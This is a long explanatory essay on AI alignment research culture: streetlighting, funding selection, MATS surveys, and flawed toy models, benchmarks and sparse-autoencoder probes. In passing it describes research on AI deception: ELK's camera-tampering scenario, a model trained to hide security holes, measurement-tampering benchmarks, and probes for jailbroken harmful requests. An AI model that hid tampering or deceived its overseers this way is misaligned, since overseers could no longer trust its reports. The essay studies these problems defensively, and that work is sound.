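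Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel defended mainstream work, although he thinks mathematical research on alignment is neglected and possibly crucial. He had helped to organise a conference that Wentworth praised in the post that blamed the state of the field on people avoiding hard problems. Oldenziel shared some of Wentworth's worries but thought that dismissing almost everything was unfair and uninformed. He said that frightening demonstrations aren't deep science but have probably influenced policy much more than long conceptual essays. He also expected experiments on ordinary neural networks to be essential for building a theory of them. He thought that theory might come too late or fail altogether while practical methods succeed, and that if theory does succeed, it will be by engaging with mundane practical matters.

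One commenter accepted that practical research is valuable but asked where an additional researcher would do the most good. The commenter argued that so many people already do practical work that one more adds little, whereas the prospects are poor without progress in theory. This position is much easier to defend than the four-step conclusion, because the commenter grants that a newcomer's project helps and claims only that another project would have helped more.

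Another participant described the hard parts as problems that lead to failure if nobody ever solves them, and added that people who don't understand these problems may still prevent earlier disasters. On this account, the field as a whole has to deal with the hard parts, but not every project does.

### Counting the people who work on them

The premise that most newcomers' work misses the hard parts is quantitative, and the best-known attempt to support a similar claim covers the whole field, not just newcomers. In *PSA*, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026) listed those they knew of who worked on alignment: ARC, probably a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. They described much of the rest of the safety community as doing indirect work, such as evaluations, control, policy and demonstrations.

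They published the post on 12 June and claimed in its title that almost nobody was working on alignment. They later changed the title to "Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment". In a note, they called the original unnecessarily provocative and explained that they had written the post very quickly after meeting someone who assumed that a large part of the community worked directly on the problem. Neither of them works on alignment, and they said they weren't claiming that people had made a mistake. The new claim is much narrower, since someone who studies how today's models generalise is plainly working on alignment in an ordinary sense.

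Commenters had trouble with even the narrower version. One asked why ARC's speculative kind of interpretability counted when nobody else's did. Another couldn't tell whether Nguyen and Barnett meant methods that would work at any level of capability or only for the earliest superintelligent systems, which could then help to align their successors. The second goal might be much easier and might be enough. This commenter also noted that they had included some of DeepMind's work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, although debate clearly fails the stricter test.

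The longest reply is apparently by Christiano, since another comment, which defends ARC and incremental work, quotes "me from 10 years ago" and the words that follow are his. The reply estimates that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, which it calls fewer than one might think but far from almost nobody. If that means about 300, it is between a quarter and a half of the 600 to 1,200 people that various estimates give for technical safety work. The two sides' counts differ so much because the reply includes honesty training, interpretability and methods for supervising models on tasks that people struggle to check.

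The reply accepts that more effort has gone into incremental improvements than into methods that would work at any scale. The reason it gives is that many researchers now hope to align slightly superhuman systems first and go on from there, "building the plane as we fly it". It also defends people who look for misalignment instead of fixing it, arguing that better examples of what goes wrong will make alignment easier to improve. Its author says they might suggest making model organisms if asked for the best way to work on alignment.

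If the author is Christiano, he has no obvious motive to play down the hard parts. He helped set out ELK, and ARC is first on Nguyen and Barnett's list. The reply calls ARC's work some of the most promising on the conceptual difficulties, and says there is a real chance that other methods will break down during very rapid AI progress. But it also says it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental work doesn't help. This shows that someone can understand the hard parts well and still reject the critics' conclusion, though it doesn't prove that incremental work helps.

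None of these counts separates newcomers from everyone else. Soares was describing his impression of people entering the field in 2022, and while writing his list he was pleasantly surprised by how many research directions had some bearing on the problem. To support the premise, someone would have to sample fellowship projects, name a hard part, and have several people independently judge whether each project is relevant to it. The result would probably depend on the hard part chosen. For example, Finke and colleagues' model that hides security holes is directly relevant to ELK but not obviously relevant to the sharp left turn.

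### Bad attempts and good reasons to wait

A project can directly address a hard part of the problem and still fail. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes entries to a contest for solutions to the vault problem. One group of proposals started from two situations with identical videos. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen it. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, because it relies only on what a viewer would see. So the designers could reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is really happening. This is clever and addresses the right difficulty, but a reporter could also earn the reward by varying its answers with some detail unrelated to the diamond, and people who can't see the theft would struggle to notice.

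A project with an ordinary format can still address the hard parts of the problem. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, includes a set of small computer programs about a diamond in a vault. Each program takes three measurements: how shiny the shiniest object in the vault is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, a robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while changes to the vault's code fake the other two results. All three measurements indicate that the diamond is there. The researchers know it isn't, so they can score a method on whether it detects the difference.

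Suppose a newcomer writes a similar set of programs, but every program that fakes a measurement is longer than the ones that don't. A detector could get a perfect score by counting lines. If the newcomer can't say why the original researchers wanted the measurements to agree, the project is a copy, and it has also lost its connection to ELK. Another newcomer might carefully develop a new way to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests and understand every part of it. Nobody could fairly call that work a copy, but Soares would say that it misses the hard part. Either charge can be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

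Researchers can also have good reasons to leave a hard part alone. The DeepMind interpretability team, for example, considers it extremely important to detect deception in future models that might reason in lists of numbers instead of words. But the team is so unsure what these models will look like that it finds the problem hard to study productively now. In such cases it usually prefers to wait for models that show the problem more clearly.

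Sometimes researchers can imitate the missing conditions instead. To prepare for an AI whose answers people can't judge, the same team suggests barring researchers from reading a current model's answers and letting only a weaker model see them. A newcomer could do that in a ten-week project.

Soares supports work on other real problems, since he thinks solving his hard part is necessary but not sufficient. A reply to his criticism of ELK recommends finding the hardest difficulties one can state concretely and working on them, while expecting others to turn up later. A newcomer who follows this advice will leave out some hard parts on purpose and should be able to name them.

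## Why newcomers might drift towards easy problems

Newcomers who can name the hard parts of alignment may still not keep working on them. John Wentworth tried to explain why in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a LessWrong post from December 2024. It opens with an old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. *Streetlighting* means choosing a problem because it is easy to make progress on rather than because solving it matters most.

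Wentworth believes that the large majority of people in AI safety are now streetlighting. He doesn't argue for this in the post, because he thinks answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. Instead, he refers readers to Soares's review of research plans and to a series of his own posts. His account therefore explains something that many of his readers don't think is happening, and he apologises to them for speculating about their thinking.

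### Who stays and who leaves

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who join a programme such as MATS or get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on ELK, the problem of the vault and the camera. She learns much more about why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is not making progress towards solving it, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems. He produces some small results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

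Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to decide whether alignment succeeds. But funders can easily see that Bob has results, and can hardly measure how those results affect humanity's chances of survival. Alice might instead have stayed on the hard problem until she burned out or her money ran out. One commenter described a similar experience of working on the hard problem for months at a time, alone and without funding, and burning out each time.

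An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 newcomers work on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. In each funding round, someone on a hard problem has a 10% chance of producing the output that renews their funding, and someone on an easy problem has a 70% chance. Everyone else leaves. On average, the numbers remaining are:

| | Hard problems | Easy problems | Share on hard problems |
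|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one round | 50 × 0.1 = 5 | 50 × 0.7 = 35 | 12.5% |
| After two rounds | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 35 × 0.7 = 24.5 | 2% |

An average of half a person means that in about 60% of runs of this example, nobody is left on the hard problems. This happens even though no one in the example copied anyone, lost their nerve or changed their mind about what matters.

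The example doesn't show which work is more valuable. If the first 50 people had been trying to build perpetual-motion machines, the numbers would be the same and the funders would have chosen well. Wentworth grants that under his model the easy things could turn out to be the right ones.

He thinks companies select ideas in a similar way. In his imaginary example, a chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to build human-level AI and also needs a safety strategy. He consults two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's view rules out racing, but a loose reading of Paul's sometimes allows it, so Sam adopts Paul's. The version that reaches Sam's staff is more favourable to racing than anything Paul believes. Newcomers who join the company learn that version as the standard account of the problem.

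### Carol turns back

Selection doesn't explain why individual newcomers choose easy problems, so Wentworth gives the example of Carol, who also starts on ELK. She notices that trial and error stops working when nobody can detect tampering with the sensors. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors, and Wentworth says this is the first time she has thought about the core of ELK. Within seconds she sees that she has no idea where to start, and by reflex she goes back to something easier.

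In this account Carol flinches first and finds a reason afterwards. Wentworth lists four common ones:

1. She adds an assumption that makes the problem simpler, and claims that it is impossible without the assumption.
2. She says she isn't trying to solve the whole problem, but hopes the easier version will be useful progress.
3. She says her work is only meant for near-term AI, which may then solve the harder problems.
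4. She doesn't think about whether the easier problem brings anyone closer to aligning superintelligence. The people around her treat her work as useful, and that is enough. Wentworth thinks this is the most common case.

The second and third reasons are also positions that experienced researchers hold after a lot of thought. Rohin Shah defended something like the second against Richard Ngo, and many researchers who hope to align slightly superhuman systems first would accept the third. The order in which Carol thought of things helps to judge her, but a reason she found after flinching can still be a good one, so anyone judging her project has to examine it.

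Wentworth's evidence for the flinch is mostly his impression of people he has talked to. He adds that the first reason apparently came up very reliably in a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. One commenter doubted that researchers flinch like this, because people in the field gain respect for pointing out a new difficulty. Another, who teaches problem-solving and sometimes deliberately tries to get students stuck, said that they usually go quiet and that the real thinking seems to start then. Carol's reaction in the first few seconds may matter much less than whether she comes back to the problem the next day.

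### What the next newcomers see

The fourth reason applies even if Carol doesn't flinch. It's enough that she takes her idea of useful work from other people, because selection has already affected who those people are. In the invented example, 49 out of every 50 people remaining after two rounds work on easy problems. If the next 100 newcomers split in the same proportion, only two will start on hard problems.

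A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that newcomers drift towards easy problems because people naturally copy those who seem to be doing well. In the post's account, the signs of doing well are money, confidence that one's work is useful, and belonging to a growing group. Researchers who study interpretability or train models to follow instructions have all of these, while the older theorists, who mostly say that the problem is hard and they don't know what they're doing, have few.

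The same post compares interpretability to the space race. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, which may help explain why the United States once spent 4.4% of its federal budget on space. The author suspects that interpretability has grown partly because companies can use it to build better products, and gives one example, a team that used interpretability benchmarks to help design a faster kind of language model. This is some evidence that the research has commercial uses, but it is little evidence of why newcomers choose it. In a 2024 survey, MATS found that an interest in interpretability was common among former fellows who were continuing in research. They may have copied each other, or they may have had good reasons to think the subject promising.

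Deadlines also make easy problems more attractive. A fellow who has 10 to 12 weeks before a symposium has good reason to avoid a problem that might produce nothing. One former fellow told MATS that the research proposal and a five-minute talk had taken quite a lot of time away from research. Another had about ten project ideas and planned to start with "the quicker, tractable ones", especially those that connected with other people's work. A third had found short-term grants too stressful to continue with.

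A commenter on Wentworth's post who had recently stopped chasing papers said that almost all junior researchers chase them for too long. The commenter thought one good paper was well worth having because it shows that the researcher can do the work, but said they would have stopped sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress.

In the same discussion, a physics doctoral student asked how to get into alignment without streetlighting, and worried that MATS would lead to it. Someone replied that the student could do a project of doubtful value, use the time to argue with other fellows about what matters, and drop the project afterwards. TsviBT, who advises people to work on the hardest parts from scratch, thought the pressure would outlast the programme, since the student would next have to apply for an extension, a grant or a job. A commenter who seems to work at MATS defended its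 mentoring but agreed that fellows shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early. They hoped to find money for some fellows to explore for one to two years without six-month deadlines.

In the invented example, replacing two funding rounds with one long one would leave five people on hard problems instead of half a person, even if the extra time didn't improve their chances. Longer funding also protects people who are getting nowhere and haven't noticed. Wentworth has argued elsewhere that a lot of money from funders who can't judge the work would fill the field with useless projects, until newcomers mostly learned from those. His opponent replied that France has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the much larger United States, and gave much of the credit to France's many permanent, publicly funded posts. But mathematicians can check each other's proofs, and someone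 else in that discussion pointed out that an alignment paper can contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems, a flaw that is much harder to check for.

### What the career surveys can test

If Wentworth is right about selection, people with visible output should get funding more often. A survey that MATS ran in 2025 gives results by cohort for 106 former fellows. Of the 43 whose latest cohort fell between summer 2023 and summer 2024, about 79% had published something since the programme and 77% had received funding. Of the 63 from the next two cohorts, 54% had published and 25% had received funding. This fits the prediction but only weakly supports it, because the earlier fellows had had more time to do both. The cohort figures also don't show whether the fellows who published were the ones who received funding.

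The survey also asked how MATS had helped. Improved research or technical skill was the most common single answer, with 32 mentions. But a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21), which all help a person look credible to others, together got more than twice as many.

Selection through grants matters most for people without a steady job. In its 2024 survey of 72 fellows from its first four programmes, MATS found that 49% were working or interning in alignment and another 29% were doing independent research. Among fellows in the spring 2024 extension, it reported that 33% were doing independent research and 17% had not found employment by December 2024. So a large minority were probably in something like Alice and Bob's position. For the others, an employer chooses the problem and decides how long to wait for results.

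These surveys tend to miss people like Alice. More than half of the former fellows didn't answer the 2024 survey, and MATS warns that the people who answered in 2025 were mostly the engaged and successful ones. Someone who tried a hard problem, failed and left the field has little reason to respond. Neither survey recorded whether people had worked on hard or easy problems. A funder could test the idea much better by sorting its old applications into hard and easy problems, without looking at the outcomes, and then comparing how often it renewed funding for each group.

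### Student clubs

Wentworth mainly blames recruitment. He says most people have come into alignment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He describes the members as ordinary science and engineering undergraduates from ordinary universities, and thinks they aren't skilled enough to see how to start on the hard problems.

MATS's figures don't match this picture well. A commenter giving the MATS view said that only about 20% of fellows in the previous four or so programmes were undergraduates, and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among sources of applicants, after personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. For winter 2023–24, MATS reported that 48% of its 63 fellows were studying for a degree, including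 master's degrees and doctorates, and that 10% already had a PhD. Among those who answered the 2024 survey, 40% had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD.

Thomas Kwa made the same objection about a year after the post appeared, when LessWrong users reviewed the posts of 2024. He gave the post −4 points and said Wentworth was wrong about several things that anyone could check, including the technical background of MATS fellows. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* listed Kwa's review among those the organisers found particularly interesting.

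Kwa is right about the typical fellow, but the figures don't completely refute the claim about clubs. Someone could join a club at 19 and apply to MATS six years later on a friend's recommendation. Four out of five fellows in the 2024 survey also had no doctorate. But Wentworth cares about skills rather than degrees, and has only an undergraduate degree, so the share with doctorates doesn't show whether fellows have the skills he means.

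The way MATS chose fellows in 2026 gives him better support. MATS used a language model to grade applicants for its empirical track, then combined the grades:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Mathematics made up a fifth of the technical execution grade, or 7% of the total score. Machine-learning engineering counted for two and a half times as much. MATS also multiplied the research grade by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the projects they applied for. A physicist with full marks but distant experience would therefore score 0.80, compared with 1.00 for someone with the same marks and directly relevant experience. About 600 of the highest scorers went on to the mentors.

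That formula is a reasonable way to find people who can finish a machine-learning experiment in ten weeks, though it also favours people who already do the kind of work the mentors do. It applied only to the empirical track, but more than twice as many applicants chose that track as chose theory.

### Would physicists do better?

Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. He says that physicists who understand the hard parts tend to immediately see ways to approach them, citing people he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. In the comments he explained that he meant their knowledge of applied mathematics more than their raw intelligence. People usually find a way into a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something familiar and borrowing the tools that worked there. He had tried to train newcomers to do this and concluded that nothing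 replaces years of technical study. He thinks self-study could in principle supply most of the knowledge, but people who try it often lose motivation. He would also like these recruits to form a mostly separate community, so that the present field's idea of success doesn't pull them back.

If he is right, physicists would have less reason to avoid hard problems and a better chance of getting funding again. In the invented example, raising the chance of output on hard problems from 10% to 40% would leave eight people working on them after two rounds.

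But Wentworth's evidence has the same weakness as the MATS surveys. The people at ILIAD were still working on alignment, and any physicists who had tried the hard problems and given up probably weren't there. One commenter asked whether anybody had set physics postdocs to work on the core problems, to see if they made progress or only spent longer stuck. His post doesn't describe any such trial.

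Another commenter doubted that physics was the right background and thought a willingness to stay confused mattered more. The commenter said that Darwin and Einstein went for years without publishable results on their main questions. If good alignment researchers are like that, recruiting them won't be enough, because they would fail every funding round until they had results.

### Good reasons to look under the light

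Kwa's main objection was that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". Suppose that solving one problem would do 100 units of good but a newcomer has a 1% chance of solving it, while solving a second would do 2 units of good and the newcomer has a 50% chance. Each project is worth one unit on average. Researchers are right to consider their chance of success, and go wrong only if they ignore how much success would matter. Kwa accepted that researchers sometimes make this mistake, and that AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

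The drunk in the joke also knows where he dropped his keys. Alignment researchers disagree about which parts of the problem are hard, so many of them must be working on the wrong parts. One commenter concluded that refusing to give up can be as wasteful as streetlighting, and guessed that it has done the field about as much harm. Alice, who left after a few months with a clear idea of why she was stuck, may have made the best decision of anyone in Wentworth's story.

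Researchers can also make hard problems easier to study. In a separate argument about interpretability, one participant said that no topic is under a streetlight until somebody builds one. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues did something like this for ELK with small programs about a diamond in a vault, which let newcomers run experiments on a hard part of the problem. TsviBT, arguing the other side, replied that there may be no pleasant, well-lit path to the important questions, and that a field that keeps promising to get to them later is streetlighting.

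Leo Gao objected that most work in any field is poor, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth agreed about the proportion but said that in alignment the poor work also spreads best. Gao answered that popularity had been a bad guide in mainstream AI too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and hardly anyone noticed the paper showing how predictably such models improve with size, though both later proved very important.

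Gao then suggested interpretability as popular work that might lead somewhere, and Wentworth largely agreed. He thought 90% of it was poor, but that the pressures on it weren't too bad and that it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. This concession greatly narrows the group his criticism applies to, because interpretability is one of the most common choices for newcomers.

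Other reviewers disagreed about the psychology. One called armchair theories about opponents' mental failings their least favourite kind of LessWrong post, and thought the solution "recruit smarter people" was neither interesting nor insightful. Another found the idea of the flinch insightful and gave the post +4, but questioned the assumption that researchers must face the problem directly, arguing that people with well-developed taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity.

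Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organise ILIAD, replied with a parody of the story about Sam. In it, a physicist called John can write a critique by engaging carefully with other researchers' work or by dismissing it provocatively. He chooses dismissal because it doesn't require him to understand what they are doing. Kwa similarly guessed that the post had earned its 328 points by being provocative. If so, forum readers had rewarded Wentworth for something easy to notice, much as his imaginary funders rewarded Bob.

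## Toy models, benchmarks and techniques whose results misled

A newcomer who copies a published study also copies any mistake in it. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found faults in a toy model, in many safety benchmarks, in the use of a popular interpretability tool and in experiments on AI deception. These cases aren't accusations of cargo-cult work, since many of the original researchers were experienced and could explain the purpose of each step, and some found the fault themselves. Their studies had the form of good research but lacked a check needed to support the conclusion.

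### A network that seemed to do too much

A neural network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over several neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. This works because only a few concepts are in use at once, so the patterns rarely interfere. It is harder to tell whether a network can also carry out more calculations than it has neurons. If large models do this, researchers who study neurons one at a time will miss many of those calculations.

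In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built a toy model that seemed to handle 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. They used it to test a new method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. At any moment most of the inputs were zero, and the rest lay between −1 and 1. For every input x, the network had to output x + ReLU(x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron applies ReLU, so one neuron can compute it for one input, and 50 neurons should be enough for 50 inputs.

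Braun and colleagues compared the trained network with exactly that strategy, which gets 50 inputs right and ignores the others. An active input is positive half the time, and ignoring it then costs an average squared error of 1/3. The average over all 100 inputs is:

(50 × 0 + 50 × 1/2 × 1/3) / 100 = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

The trained network got this down to about 0.06. Its weights also didn't favour any input over another, so it appeared to compute all 100 functions. Braun and colleagues suspected that this might differ from true computation in superposition but couldn't settle the question, so they called it "compressed computation" to avoid confusion.

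The trouble came from a leak between the inputs. The network first spread its 100 inputs over 1,000 numbers, using a random direction for each input. These directions were almost at right angles but not exactly, so reading one input back also picked up traces of the others. One path carried the numbers straight to the output without passing through the neurons. If M stands for the mixing, this path delivered x − Mx instead of x. The neurons had to supply whatever was still missing from the target:

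(x + ReLU(x)) − (x − Mx) = ReLU(x) + Mx

Training therefore rewarded the neurons for correcting the leak as well as for computing ReLU. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the network's whole advantage depended on the leak. They trained a simpler network directly on ReLU(x) + Mx and got the same results. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the 50-neuron strategy on sparse inputs. When they made M random and gradually increased its size, the advantage grew, up to a point.

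The remaining possible explanation was that the leak only helped training find a clever solution, which would then work without the leak. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by training a network with the leak, then continuing its training on clean targets. Its error went straight back to that of the 50-neuron strategy.

Researchers soon supplied this missing check. LessWrong's *Comp-In-Sup* page dates the first post about the leak to 23 June 2025, about five months after the original paper. The two main contributors did the work in mentoring programmes for people starting out in alignment research. Their supervisor, Stefan Heimersheim, was also an author of the original paper. Anyone who used the toy model in the meantime to test an interpretability method would have been looking for something it didn't contain.

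Lucius Bushnaq, another co-author of the original paper, suggested in a comment that researchers might get genuine computation in superposition by punishing large errors more heavily. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the leaking path and scored the network by the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. A network that gets half its outputs exactly right and the other half wrong by 1 has an average squared error of 0.5, while one that is wrong by 0.7 everywhere has 0.49, so squaring hardly distinguishes them. With fourth powers the averages are 0.5 and 0.24, so training strongly favours spreading the error out.

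The new network handled all 100 inputs about equally well, with about 1/28 the error of the 50-neuron strategy. Each input had its own code of five to seven neurons. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activity onto the neurons of another with an equally long code, the output always switched to match. They couldn't explain all the exact weights, but the toy model can now serve its original purpose because researchers know most of what a good interpretability method should find in it.

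### Safety scores that rise with ability

Benchmarks can have a similar problem. A model might get a better safety score simply because it is more capable, in which case we learn little from the score about safety as a separate property. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested dozens of models to find out how often this happens.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varies most between models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation in the scores, and they treated it as each model's general ability. Finally, they ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the ability ranking and each safety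 ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to mean | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
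| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to talk it into harmful answers | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

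For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A researcher who reports a better TruthfulQA score as progress in honesty may therefore only have made a model that knows more. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were strongly correlated with capability. They used the term *safetywashing* for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, whether or not it is intentional.

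The clearest example concerns calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, while another assigns 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a perfectly calibrated model that is right with probability p, the score is p(1 − p), or 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. The second model therefore looks much better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Among chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another measure, which excludes accuracy from the calculation, had a 20.1% correlation.

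The Brier score works well for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, because the model's accuracy may hardly change. Someone who uses it to compare different models can no longer rely on that. Ren and colleagues found that a benchmark's makers can't easily stop others from using it for something other than its intended purpose. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a set of unambiguous questions only as an ordinary question-answering comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported scores on the unambiguous set as a safety result.

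The missing check is to calculate how closely safety scores correlate with general ability. Ren and colleagues recommended reporting this correlation for every new safety benchmark. The correlation doesn't settle whether a benchmark is worth using, since it can be low because the benchmark measures nothing much, or high because more capable models really are safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues accepted this, but argued that problems where safety improves with capability will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on ones that won't.

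That argument is weaker for the cases that most worry alignment researchers. In the vault and camera example, an honest AI and a dishonest one could both know that the diamond was gone. A correlation across today's models can't show whether knowledge and honesty will still go together in later ones. Ren and colleagues partly allowed for this by recommending that researchers recalculate the correlations as training methods change. But they also concluded that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, because predictions based on verbal arguments had matched the correlations so badly. Soares and other critics who rely on such arguments mostly make claims about future systems, and correlations among the chat models of 2024 can't refute those claims.

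### Whether a benchmark measures what it is named after

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, since nobody can measure personality the way they measure height. By 1955 they had developed the idea of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats construct validity as a matter of degree, since a score can be strong or weak evidence for a claim about a model.

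Researchers can partly check whether a test measures what it is meant to by comparing it with other tests. Two tests of the same ability should broadly agree, and tests of different abilities should give different results. Psychologists call these properties *convergent validity* and *discriminant validity*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together to some degree. A safety benchmark that ranks models almost exactly as an ability test does has poor discriminant validity.

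To find out how often researchers check such things, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening out irrelevant ones with a language model left 522. Then 29 experts examined those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

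Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Alignment benchmarks, about 8% of the sample, often measured contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or gave estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Suppose two models answer separate random samples of 100 questions and score 80% and 84%. The standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the gap could easily be luck. If a newcomer copies the usual table of scores, without error bars, the table won't show readers this uncertainty.

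In 42.6% of the papers, benchmark makers also reused at least some material from existing benchmarks. Others use exams written for people, which can introduce unintended problems. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well it does with larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

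These percentages are approximate. One main reviewer judged each paper, and when a second person reviewed 46 of them, the two agreed only moderately. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. The main finding would still hold with a fair amount of error, because nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere and the benchmarks came from conferences that newcomers are likely to treat as models of good practice.

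Many of the papers lacked an argument connecting their questions to their claims. Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist that asks benchmark makers to define what they are measuring, rule out other skills that could affect the score, and justify their choice of tasks. The checklist is only a partial correction, because someone can fill in the space for "construct validity" without finding out whether the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

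### The interpretability tool that lost to a simpler one

Interpretability researchers had a harder problem than benchmark makers because nobody knows which concepts a language model uses. Their most popular method of looking for these concepts was the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which Cunningham and colleagues applied to language models in 2023.

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. Here the input is x, the list of numbers that makes up a language model's internal activity at one point in a text. The SAE first turns x into a much longer list z, in which each entry is the strength of one component, and then uses z to rebuild x as closely as it can. In a simple form:

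z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vz + c

Training adjusts the weights W and V and the constants b and c to reduce both the squared difference between x and the copy x̂ and the number of nonzero entries in z. The second requirement makes the SAE *sparse*, meaning it has to describe each piece of activity with a few components from a set that can number more than 100,000. Researchers then read the passages that activate a component most strongly and try to label it, for example as "question marks".

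Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became so popular because the labels people give their components often make sense. But researchers had no list of the model's true concepts, so they mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed the model's activity, how few components they used, and how easily people could label those components. An SAE can do well on all three measures and still not help with a practical task.

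In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried one. They wanted to detect from a model's internal activity whether a user was asking for something harmful, even when the user disguised the request with a jailbreak. The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers have long used such probes, which take very little compute to train.

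The team expected SAEs to do best on unfamiliar data. A probe that uses all the numbers in x can pick up accidental features of its training examples, but one that uses only a few meaningful SAE components should be less likely to. So the researchers trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others that used different jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

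The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, meaning it would score a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 999 times in 1,000. A probe using a single SAE component couldn't fit the training examples well. One using about 20 components could, and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

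Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on x̂, the SAE's copy of the activity. On familiar kinds of prompts, these probes scored less than 0.003 below probes trained on the original activity, but on unfamiliar kinds they scored 0.048 below, or 0.039 after the extra training. The SAE was apparently discarding information that mattered for the unfamiliar prompts, which were the cases the researchers cared about.

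The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because an SAE component for question marks had helped the team notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team corrected this before training the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned to detect question marks. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could identify such dataset faults about as well.

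*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that the researchers wanted SAEs to outperform other methods and were repeatedly "tricked by promising results". The improvements disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

That comparison had been missing. Cunningham and colleagues had shown that an SAE's components were easier to label than neurons, and that finding still stands. The mistake was to infer that components people can label would also be the best ones for detecting harmful requests. Someone who joined the field in 2024 and trained a slightly better SAE could have followed every accepted standard without testing that inference.

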